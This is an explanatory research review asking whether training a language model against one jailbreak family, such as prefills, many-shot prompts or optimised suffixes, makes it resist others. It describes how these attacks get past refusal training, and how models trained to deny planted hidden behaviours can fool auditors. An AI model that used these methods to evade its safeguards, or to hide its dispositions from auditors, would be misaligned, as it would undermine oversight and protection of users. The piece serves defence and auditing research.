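# Whether training a language model to resist one elicitation attack makes it resist others

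## What it means for resistance to one attack to carry over to another

Developers train large language models to withhold certain things. A model may have enough knowledge of chemistry to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuse to do so. A model that researchers have given a hidden goal may deny having one. An elicitation attack is an input, or a way of sampling from the model, that brings out what the model withholds by default. When an auditor uses one to find out what the model would do without such restraints, it is called a probe.

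When an attack works, developers usually respond with adversarial training. They collect cases in which the attack succeeded, pair each one with the response they wanted, and train the model on the pairs. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call this the standard technique for patching flaws as they appear. It often makes the attack fail, but it may not help against attacks that were absent from the training. People who defend models and people who audit them both care whether it does, for opposite reasons.

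### The chat format, and where each attack enters it

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Chat software uses a template to add the roles of user and assistant, which this process doesn't have on its own. The template places the developer's standing instructions between special marker tokens that label them as the system turn, then the person's message between markers for the user turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces an end-of-turn marker. Most safety training happens inside this template, so the model learns what to write after the assistant marker when a certain kind of request comes before it.

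The markers are labels and don't enforce anything. Anwar and colleagues point out that any token of the input can in principle influence every token of the output. Someone who wants the withheld material can therefore try to get it by manipulating different parts of the input. An attack family is a group of attacks that manipulate the input in the same way.

| Attack family | What changes in the input | Where the model starts writing |
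|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The wording of the request, which asks the model to answer as a character without its usual rules | Start of the assistant's turn |
| Many-shot prompting | The bulk of the prompt, which fills up with examples of the unwanted behaviour for the model to continue | Start of the assistant's turn |
| Optimised suffix | The end of the request, where a string found by automated search follows it | Start of the assistant's turn |
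| Prefill | The opening of the answer, which the attacker writes | Partway through the assistant's turn |
| User persona sampling | The last marker, which opens a user's turn instead of the assistant's | Start of a user's turn |
| Text completion (third-person sampling) | Everything: there are no markers, only plain text about the assistant | Wherever the text breaks off |

Role-play, many-shot prompting and optimised suffixes leave the template unchanged, so anyone with a chat window can try them, though a suffix must first be found by a search. The best-known search method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, to pick token swaps that make a chosen opening more likely. The resulting suffix tends to look like gibberish. The chosen opening is usually a phrase of agreement, so suffixes are more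 similar to prefills than they appear in the table. Both start the answer with compliant words, but a suffix gets the model to write them, while a prefill inserts them directly. Current models are poor at switching to a refusal after such an opening. Anwar and colleagues suggest this is probably because fine-tuning mostly alters the first few tokens of an answer.

Prefill, user persona sampling and text completion require control over the raw input, which some programming interfaces give but ordinary chat products do not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours for auditors to find, therefore treats ordinary chat as the default and adds these methods as separate tools. Its user-sampling tool gives the model a system prompt, or a conversation so far, followed by the marker for a user's turn, and records what the model writes as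 the user. Its text-completion tool sends a bare string with no roles. *AuditBench* credits both methods to a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The hope is that a model that learned to hide something as the assistant will not hide it when writing as somebody else.

### Three outcomes of the training

If a developer trains a model against prefills and new prefills still succeed, the model has no resistance to carry over to other attacks. Red-teamers who work by hand produce few examples, and Anwar and colleagues cite a case in which adversarial training did not reliably stop later attacks by the same method, perhaps because models pick up accidental features of the training examples.

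If fresh prefills fail, the model could be in any of three conditions. In route closure, the other families of attack work as well as before. In general suppression, many families fail, including some that the training did not cover, but the model still has the disposition. A disposition is what the model would do or pursue if nothing held it back, as distinct from what a particular probe shows. In removal, the disposition is gone, so the attacks have nothing to bring out.

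Experimenters test for carry-over by keeping one family of attacks out of training and using it only for testing. Leave-one-family-out testing repeats this for each family. For example, the experimenter trains on every family except role-play and tests on role-play, then does the same with prefill. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack gets the withheld behaviour.

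Testing a model on a held-out family of attacks is stricter than testing it on held-out examples from families used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, meaning not to put their hidden behaviour into words, and then measured confessions on 50 prompts and prefills the models had not seen. The training attacks already included direct questions, role-play scenarios and prefills, so a low score on this test shows resistance to new attacks of familiar kinds. The training left out user persona sampling and text completion, so those are the held-out families for these models.

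A large fall in ASR on a held-out family rules out pure route closure, since under route closure that family should have kept working. It does much less to separate suppression from removal, because both predict the fall. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

P(removal | fall) / P(suppression | fall) = [P(fall | removal) / P(fall | suppression)] × [P(removal) / P(suppression)]

When a fall is about equally likely under either hypothesis, the factor in the first bracket is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Testing more held-out families helps a little, because suppression may leave gaps that removal should not. One successful elicitation is enough to refute removal. Even a long run of failures is weaker evidence in removal's favor, because the next family might have worked.

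Evidence on forgetting also suggests fairly consistently that fine-tuning suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. Anwar and colleagues review several studies in which fine-tuning appears to add only a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuned models could still perform tasks they seemed to have forgotten when given specialised prompts or a little further training on those tasks. The survey also reports a study in which fine-tuning added new capabilities, so the wrapper description may not apply in every case.

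### Evidence that could tell suppression from removal

Failed attacks cannot show whether training removed a disposition or only suppressed it, but the model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nobody is asking about the disposition, can provide evidence. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess to behaviours planted in them, the models confessed far less often, but every one still showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct did. This is a clear case of suppression without removal, although the experimenters had arranged for it by mixing 1,000 transcripts of the planted behaviour into the training so that it would survive. Observing ordinary use works for things a model does unprompted, such as flattering people. It is of little use for dangerous knowledge, because a model may behave well in ordinary use whether or not it has kept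 the knowledge.

The model's internal states are another source of evidence. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into features that a person can often name. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. If a feature tied to the hidden behaviour is active while the model denies the behaviour, suppression looks more likely. This inference is uncertain, because a model can represent a topic without being disposed to act on it, and either tool can miss what is there. Changing the activations can also produce misleading answers. When Sheshadri and colleagues added a vector meant to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

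The cleanest test uses a backdoor, a response that someone plants through the training data so that a particular input triggers it. The experimenter trains the model against other attacks and then presents the trigger. If the planted behaviour appears, the disposition survived. Its absence is better evidence of removal than many failed guesses would be, because the experimenter knows exactly which input used to work. However, the training might have only broken the link between the trigger and the behaviour, so that another input could still produce it.

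Known triggers exist mainly in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. However, Anwar and colleagues propose that developers add harmless dummy poison to pretraining data and observe its effects. They intend this to measure how vulnerable a model is to poisoning, but if the poison worked, it would also give a commercial model a known trigger.

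Further training can also test whether a capability has been removed. The survey lists resistance to relearning as one of the goals of a real unlearning method. If a capability returns after training on a handful of examples, the model had probably lost little of it.

### Why defenders want carry-over and auditors do not

A defender cannot predict every future attack. If resistance carries over, training against known families of attacks also protects the model against families nobody has invented yet. Otherwise, the defender has to patch each family after it appears. For most of this work, suppressing a disposition against all attacks is as good as removing it, because a misuser cannot exploit a disposition they cannot elicit. Suppression is no longer as good when the attacker can fine-tune the model, because a small amount of further training can undo safety training.

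Using several probes helps an auditor to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose a model has learned to deny a hidden goal under direct questioning. Under route closure, the auditor can switch to another probe and still find the goal. Under general suppression, the other probes fail too, and the auditor sees the same clean results that an honest model would give. Route closure is therefore better for the auditor and worse for the defender, general suppression is the reverse, and removal is good for both.

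An auditor can run into this problem even when nobody intends to conceal anything. Developers routinely train against the failures that evaluations find, and Anwar and colleagues warn that such targeted training confounds later evaluation. Their example is ChatGPT, which showed little stereotyping in simple tests but a great deal when asked to take on a persona. Training had suppressed the stereotyping only in the simple tests, so the persona test still revealed the bias. If the resistance had carried over to personas without removing the bias, the persona test would have missed it too.

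### A measure of carry-over

A simple measure compares two relative falls. Write T₀ and T₁ for the ASR of the trained family before and after training, and H₀ and H₁ for the ASR of the held-out family. Then

carry-over ratio = [(H₀ − H₁) / H₀] ÷ [(T₀ − T₁) / T₀]

In a hypothetical example, training cuts the trained family's success rate from 80% to 5%, a relative fall of 75/80, or about 0.94. If a held-out family's rate falls from 60% to 55%, its relative fall is 5/60, or about 0.08, and the ratio is about 0.09, which is close to pure route closure. If it falls to 20% instead, its relative fall is 40/60, or about 0.67, and the ratio is about 0.71. A ratio of 1 means that the held-out family lost as large a share of its success as the trained one. A negative ratio means that training made the held-out attack work better. In the same example, a rise from 60% to 72% would give a ratio of about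 −0.21.

The ratio is only as reliable as the success rates used to calculate it. If a held-out attack worked only 4% of the time before training, chance can produce almost any ratio. A model that refuses everything scores near 1, so evaluators also need to test whether it answers harmless requests. Anwar and colleagues found that papers defined success differently. Some researchers trained a classifier to judge the answers, some judged them by hand, and some checked only whether the answer began with an expected phrase. This last method is invalid for prefill attacks if the scorer includes the prefill in the answer, because the attacker has already written the phrase. Ratios from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attacks have the same name.

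### The precedent in image classifiers

Image-recognition researchers faced the same problem some years earlier. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate distortion that makes a classifier mislabel it, and by 2019 the standard defence was to train on such images. Attacks differ in the kind of distortion they use. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel, each by a tiny amount. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels. An ℓ2 attack falls between these two, and spatial attacks rotate or shift the whole image.

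In some settings, no amount of training can make a classifier robust to two types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for a toy problem in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and a large number d of very noisy weak features, which each lean towards the label by a tiny amount η, proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature slightly, while an ℓ1 attack can put all of its change into one feature. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the ℓ∞ attack, but the ℓ1 attack can flip that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the ℓ1 attack, because one large change barely affects the sum, but the ℓ∞ attack can reverse the lean of every weak feature by shifting each one by 2η. For any classifier,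 if the ℓ∞ attack can change each feature by up to 2η and the ℓ1 attack can make changes totalling up to 2, the error averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complicated than this.

The effect was milder in real networks. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them. When the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each image, accuracy dropped to 16.4%. Training on both types raised it to 61.1%, below the 66.2% that would have been possible if the two kinds of robustness had not competed. Training on two types of attack also did not fully protect against mixtures of them. The accuracy of a network trained on both ℓ∞ and spatial attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker combined a partial rotation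 or shift with a partial ℓ∞ distortion. Attackers of language models can also combine methods, for instance by adding a prefill to a role-play request.

A model can appear to resist a second attack only because that attack searches poorly. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on handwritten digits to resist ℓ∞ attacks also appeared to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which it had not been trained against. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the gradient in that range was zero and could not guide the search. Attacks that did not use gradients broke the network easily. GCG also depends on gradients, so a fall in its success rate on a newly trained language model may only mean that the search has become harder.

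Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether resistance to one attack carries over to others, using 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. They found that the amount that carried over depended on the type of attack used in training. Training hard against elastic distortions, which warp the image, improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against all the others. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks and better against everything else. The strength of the test attacks also affected how much resistance appeared to carry over, because a weak attack can make a defence look general when it is not.

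Later the same year, the group turned held-out testing into a benchmark. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets aside six attacks and advises developers not to train on them. For each attack, it adds up a model's accuracy at six strengths, divides by the accuracy that networks reach when trained against that attack, and multiplies by 100. The model's score is the average over the six attacks. An ordinary network scored 14.0. Moderate ℓ∞ training raised the score to 42.3, so a good deal of resistance carried over. Stronger ℓ∞ training fitted the networks more closely to ℓ∞ attacks and made them less resistant to the others. Their score against ℓ∞ attacks, on a similar scale, rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while their score on the six unseen attacks fell to 37.5, and to 31.8 at the strongest setting.

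Their divisor, unlike the carry-over ratio's, allows for some attacks being hard to resist even with direct training. In another invented example, a held-out family falls from 60% to 45% while the trained family falls from 80% to 5%, for a carry-over ratio of about 0.27. If direct training on the held-out family would only have brought it down to 40%, the model got three quarters of the available improvement without seeing any examples from that family, and 0.27 understates the carry-over. The drawback is that someone has to train an extra model for every held-out family.

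The work on image classifiers applies imperfectly to language models. Researchers can compute the size of an ℓ∞ attack, but Anwar and colleagues observe that for language models, neither what the attacker can do nor what the attacker wants is clearly and formally defined. The image experiments also did not need to distinguish suppression from removal, because they measured whether a label was correct and the classifier contained nothing hidden.

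In their 2024 survey, Anwar and colleagues listed this as an open question for language models: "Does robustness against one type of attack transfer to other types of attacks?" They sorted successful jailbreaks into those that use languages or encodings that safety training barely covered, those that use personas and persuasion, and those found by automated search, and asked whether progress against one group would help against the others. They discussed whether fine-tuning removes a capability or only hides it as a separate problem, in another chapter.

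## Training models to recover from prefilled answers

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran an early and fairly clean test of this question in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They trained a model to recover from prefills, then attacked it with optimised suffixes and changed decoding settings, neither of which appeared in the training. Resistance carried over to both attacks, though unevenly.

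### Why a supplied opening gets past safety training

Refusals usually begin with one of a few stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The base version of the model, which has had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening, so safety training can look successful by doing little more than making these openings likely.

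Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Write h for a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ for its first token. The probability that the model produces the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it finishes one it has started. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first probability, so the trained model could still finish every harmful answer it starts. A prefill supplies the start, so the probability of a harmful answer then depends only on the second probability.

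To see how deep safety training goes, they took a harmful answer to each instruction and fed it one token at a time to the base model and to the safety-trained model. At each position k they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σ P_trained(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) × log [P_trained(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Deep into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model behaved much like the base model.

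Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that the first tokens matter. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The rate then reached only 4.6%. The model still improved on harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, almost as much as it did without the penalty, so the penalty didn't simply stop it from learning.

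The weakness also appears in models newer than Llama 2. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, attacked several newer open-weight models and counted an attack as successful only if the text after the prefill was harmful. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, a short fixed prefill raised the success rate from 1.9% to 65.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from zero to 82.7% for Gemma-4-E4B-IT and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B. With 500 prefilled tokens, all three exceeded 90%. These models are small, and Qwen ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the figures may not apply to larger systems.

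Yang and colleagues also tracked what happens inside the models during a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely later in the output. A refusal score measured how strongly the state pointed towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness score did the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both scores fell as the prefill went on, but only the refusal score reached the level typical of harmless requests. The refusal score recovered more strongly as the model wrote in failed attacks than in successful ones. So a prefill seems to weaken the refusal without erasing the information that the request is harmful.

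### Training on answers that turn to refusal

If models continue prefilled harmful answers because they never see one interrupted in training, developers can add examples of such interruptions. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to write the refusal from there. The text switches from answer to refusal mid-sentence, which is partly why such examples don't appear in ordinary training data.

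They mixed these examples with harmless instructions, for which the target was the original model's own answer. The training minimised

0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer to it. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model isn't trained to produce them. After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions in harmful answers. Quality on ordinary requests hardly changed: the model's win rate against an older reference model went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

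The table gives the attack success rates before and after, as averages over three runs, with the relative falls.

| Attack | Question set | ASR before | ASR after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% | 0.93 |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% | 0.94 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% | 0.92 |
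| Optimised suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 0.50 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 0.71 |
| Changed decoding settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 0.79 |
| Changed decoding settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

The fairest comparison uses only the HEx-PHI results. With the 20-token prefill as the trained attack, the carry-over ratio is about 0.53 for suffixes and 0.85 for changed decoding settings. Both ratios are well above the level that would indicate route closure, but the protection was weaker than against the prefill. Suffixes still succeeded about five times as often as the prefill, and changed decoding settings about three times as often.

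One mechanism could account for most of this. All of these attacks depend on the answer getting off to a compliant start, so their success rate is roughly

P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

A prefill guarantees a compliant opening, and a GCG suffix makes one more likely. The decoding attack varies settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and samples until a compliant opening comes up by chance. Suppose a model opens compliantly 2% of the time and always goes on to give a harmful answer when it does. Fifty independent samples then have a 64% chance of including at least one harmful answer. If recovery training makes the model continue after only 5% of compliant openings, that chance drops to about 5%, even though compliant openings are as common as before.

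This account doesn't fit the figures perfectly, because suffixes should have lost as much of their success as prefills did if only the second factor had changed. Perhaps a suffix keeps affecting the answer after the opening, and the training had no examples of switching to a refusal with a suffix in the prompt. Half of the safety examples were plain refusals from the first token, which may have made compliant openings rarer. This extra refusal practice could explain some of the carry-over, particularly against changed decoding settings. The GCG search may also have become harder.

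The training suppressed harmful answers without removing the model's ability to give them. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection, although in several cases the attack success rate was lower than for the original model. The experiment used only one model, with seven billion parameters, and the attacks were closely related. Role-play and many-shot prompting don't obviously depend on how the answer begins in the same way, so these results don't show whether recovery training would help against them.

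### Resistance to prefills without prefills in training

Other kinds of training can also help a model resist prefills. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* with supervised safe-role fine-tuning (SSRFT). They had a language model invent an honest, kind and capable character and answer several hundred items from personality and values questionnaires as that character. They also turned the items into everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours, and added 240 harmful questions that the character refuses. The training data does not include the character's description.

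The comparison model trained on the same 240 harmful questions with ordinary refusals, plus enough ordinary conversation to match the total amount of text. Both models therefore practised refusing direct questions, while prefills were a held-out family for both. The test prefill was one fixed sentence of agreement. These are the average prefill success rates over three question sets:

| Model | No added training | Ordinary refusals | Safe role |
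|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC-4B | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The column for ordinary refusals shows that refusal training produced shallow alignment. On harmful questions asked directly, it cut Llama3.1-8B's harmful answers from 68.0% to 3.1%, but the prefill still worked 42.6% of the time. If direct questions count as the trained attack, the carry-over ratio is about 0.41. Safe-role training raises it to 0.78.

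Results were more mixed for the two models that had already been through instruction tuning. Safe-role training made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct easier to attack with prefills than it had been before. It protected Qwen3-4B-Instruct against prefills better than ordinary refusal training did, but protected it less well when Pang and colleagues wrapped harmful questions in jailbreak templates. With templates from the Chinese benchmark JailBench, attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time after safe-role training and 3.2% after ordinary refusal training. Resistance to prefills evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to disguised requests, which is a reason not to read Qi and colleagues' results as evidence of general robustness.

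Pang and colleagues attribute the gains to the model adopting the safe role, but their measurements give this explanation mixed support. They scored how consistently each model answered a personality questionnaire, with lower scores meaning more consistent answers. Gemma2-2B's score barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.00, although the success rate of prefill attacks against it fell by more than fifty points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct became less consistent, with its score rising from 0.20 to 0.91, but was still hard to attack.

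Some of the resistance also came from refusing too much. When the safe-role version of Gemma2-2B was trained without the everyday situations, prefills succeeded only 4.4% of the time, but the model fully answered just 9.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous. Adding the situations raised that share to 42.0% but also raised the prefill success rate to 23.3%.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to check an answer before giving it. Their method, ReSA, has the model briefly summarize the answer it would give, compare the summary with a list of safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The rationale is that a jailbreak can disguise a request's purpose, but the answer tends to reveal it. For harmful requests, the training examples contain a harmful summary followed by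 a refusal, so they somewhat resemble recovery examples with an explanation between the harmful text and the refusal.

The roughly 80,000 training examples included jailbreaks from the existing WildJailbreak collection and from three attack methods: PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works; PAP, which uses personas and persuasion; and GPTFuzzer, which mutates known templates. TAP, ReNeLLM, DeepInception, GCG and prefills were held out for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a safety classifier as the judge, TAP's success rate fell from 58% to 15%, ReNeLLM's from 34% to 12% and DeepInception's from 48% to 1%. The success rate of PAIR, which was used in training, fell from 74% to 30%, so these three held-out attacks lost at least as large a share of their success as PAIR did.

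However, several of those held-out attacks resemble the ones used in training. TAP, like PAIR, uses another model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception hides the request in nested fiction, which is similar to the role-play framings in WildJailbreak. Prefills and GCG are further from the training data. Cao and colleagues report that ReSA resisted both better than the original model and better than a model trained on WildJailbreak with ordinary responses. To test GCG fairly, they aimed its search at the start of the hidden check, where the trained model begins writing. A ReSA model trained without the PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer examples also beat the ordinary WildJailbreak model across several jailbreaks, with about a quarter as many examples, which suggests that planning and checking helps in itself. In principle, though, an attacker who controls the raw input could write a favourable check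 as well as the opening of the answer.

The same worry applies to a defence that deliberately uses the first tokens. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down whether to comply or refuse, and then reply. Forcing the decision to "refuse" gave a safe reply every time, even before training, so a few early words do steer the rest. They trained on five families of attack that spread a harmful request over a conversation, and tested on three multi-turn benchmarks absent from the training. When an outside judge provided the training reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.2% on one benchmark and from 38.0% to 71.1% on the hardest. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions roughly doubled, to 21.6%. These attacks all go through the user's messages, and an attacker who could prefill the decision itself could presumably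 steer the reply in the same way.

### Blocking prefills without retraining the model

Yang and colleagues used their finding about fading refusal signals to build J-Anchor, a defence that does not change the model's weights. It records the refusal and harmfulness scores just before the prefill begins. If either score indicates a risky request, J-Anchor pushes the model's internal state back towards refusal whenever the refusal score drops too low, both during the prefill and while the model writes. On the three models above, this kept attack success rates at or below 3.8% for short prefills and 2.5% for 500-token ones. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, long prefills still worked 11.5% of the time on StrongREJECT.

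Pushing in random directions was far less effective on three of the four models, which supports the idea that loss of refusal lets the attack succeed. On Gemma 4, random pushes worked almost as well as the real ones, so the evidence is much weaker. J-Anchor involves no training on any attack family, and Yang and colleagues tested it only against prefills. It therefore helps explain why prefills work but provides no direct evidence that resistance to one attack carries over to others.

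A blunter approach is for the provider's programming interface to reject any request that includes the start of the answer. Whether to accept these prefills is a design choice. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's interface for Claude accepted them so that customers could steer the model. Rejecting them would stop prefill attacks through the interface but wouldn't change the model. Suffixes would work as well as before, and so would prefills by anyone who obtained the weights. Open-weight models have no such interface to restrict, because users run the software themselves.

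Such a ban would also prevent outside auditors from using the probe, because they usually have only the access that the provider sells. The provider's own staff could still use it.

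## Training models against many-shot prompts

Recovery training teaches a model to stop and refuse after its response has begun harmfully. A many-shot prompt instead gives invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, followed by the real question, and leaves the model to begin its own response. The attack gets stronger with more examples, or shots, so researchers can train a model against short prompts and test it on longer ones.

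### How the attack grows with length

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions and answers, which they shuffled and formatted as a dialogue. They tried to elicit three kinds of behaviour: help with misuse such as weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no answers that express traits such as psychopathy, and insults in reply to innocent questions. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model. On questions about deception, it gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with 8 examples in the prompt, 18.4% with 32, 51.2% with 128 and 72.7% with 205. On the psychopathy questions, around 128 examples were enough to elicit the behaviour from Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

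The examples in a many-shot prompt don't have to cover the topic of the final question. Examples from every category except deception still got harmful answers about deception, although examples about discrimination alone did not. An attacker can therefore ask for information they don't already have.

Success rates reveal little about short prompts, because they are close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. An NLL of zero means the model is certain to give that answer, and higher values mean the answer is less likely. The average followed a power law:

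NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log NLL(n) = log C − α × log n

The intercept, log C, is the height of the line at one example, so it reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with. The exponent, α, is the steepness of the line. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α), so extra examples have no effect if α is zero, and the model learns the harmful pattern faster if α is larger.

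Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety. This suggests that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so the ability that makes them more useful may also make them easier to attack.

### What training did to the intercept and the exponent

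Ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. Anil and colleagues then trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model learned to give harmless answers to prompts containing one to ten examples. The training prompts covered every combination of harmful and harmless example questions, example answers and final questions. They tested the model with up to 30 examples. The reinforcement learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. It replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and a preference model, which scores answers, penalised harmful ones.

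Both kinds of training raised the intercept again but barely changed the exponent and did not significantly change K. In the supervised model, harmless examples also stopped making harmless answers more likely, apparently because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful examples made harmful answers more likely at about the same rate as before.

As an invented example, suppose that K is zero and α is one half, so the NLL is C divided by the square root of n. If C is 4, the NLL reaches 1 after 16 examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If training then doubles C to 8, the NLL at 16 examples rises to 2 and the probability falls to about 14%. But an attacker can bring the NLL back to 1 by using 64 examples.

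Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 in this example but would be about 1,000 if α were 0.1. A higher intercept can therefore be a good defence when the exponent is small and the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is limited. Anil and colleagues accept that it might suffice for such models, but they object that attackers can combine methods. When they added a phrase of agreement after every question, including the last, the many-shot attack worked better at every length. In the invented example, a second method that cut C from 8 back to 4 would completely undo the training.

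The training failed to generalise within a single attack family. The longer test prompts used the same method as the training prompts, and adding more examples still worked despite the model's added resistance. The training did not even achieve route closure, because anyone can still use the same method with a long enough prompt. A developer who tested new questions only at the trained lengths could easily miss this failure. The carry-over ratio is also harder to interpret, because the fall in the trained family's success rate depends on how many examples the test prompts contain.

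Anil and colleagues measured likelihoods in the specially trained models only for prompts with up to about 30 examples, so the conclusion that much longer prompts would jailbreak those models is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because the power law held into the hundreds of examples for models with ordinary safety training.

### Why the exponent might survive training

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. They treat the model as if it were working out which of several tasks the prompt belongs to. It starts with a prior probability for each task and updates it with every example. With only two tasks, answering harmful questions and refusing them, the update is

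odds of the harmful task after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times more probable each example is under the harmful task than under refusal. If safety training lowers the prior odds but leaves r alone, enough examples will always outweigh it. To take another invented case, if r is 2, training that cuts the prior odds by a factor of 1,000 costs the attacker only ten more examples.

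One experiment used small models trained from scratch on synthetic text from five random processes, then fine-tuned to favour one process. Modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the models' priors a great deal but left their knowledge of the other processes mostly intact. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs altered more of that knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted priors on unsafe behaviour were lower in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. In both versions, the probability of the unsafe task still climbed with enough examples until it levelled off.

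Training seems to suppress the behaviour without removing it, but this explanation remains unproven. On real models, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as the power law and two other curves, and Arora and colleagues say they have not shown language models to be Bayesian learners. The Bayesian law and the power law also differ in how many more examples an attacker would need. In the Bayesian law, a lower prior adds a fixed number of examples, whereas in the power law, a higher C multiplies the number needed.

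In-context learning also limits what an auditor can conclude from a many-shot probe. A model that insults people after 200 examples of insults may have learned the pattern from the prompt. If the probe brings out a secret that appears in none of the examples, the evidence is much better, because the model can't have learned it from the prompt.

### Longer training prompts and cleaned input

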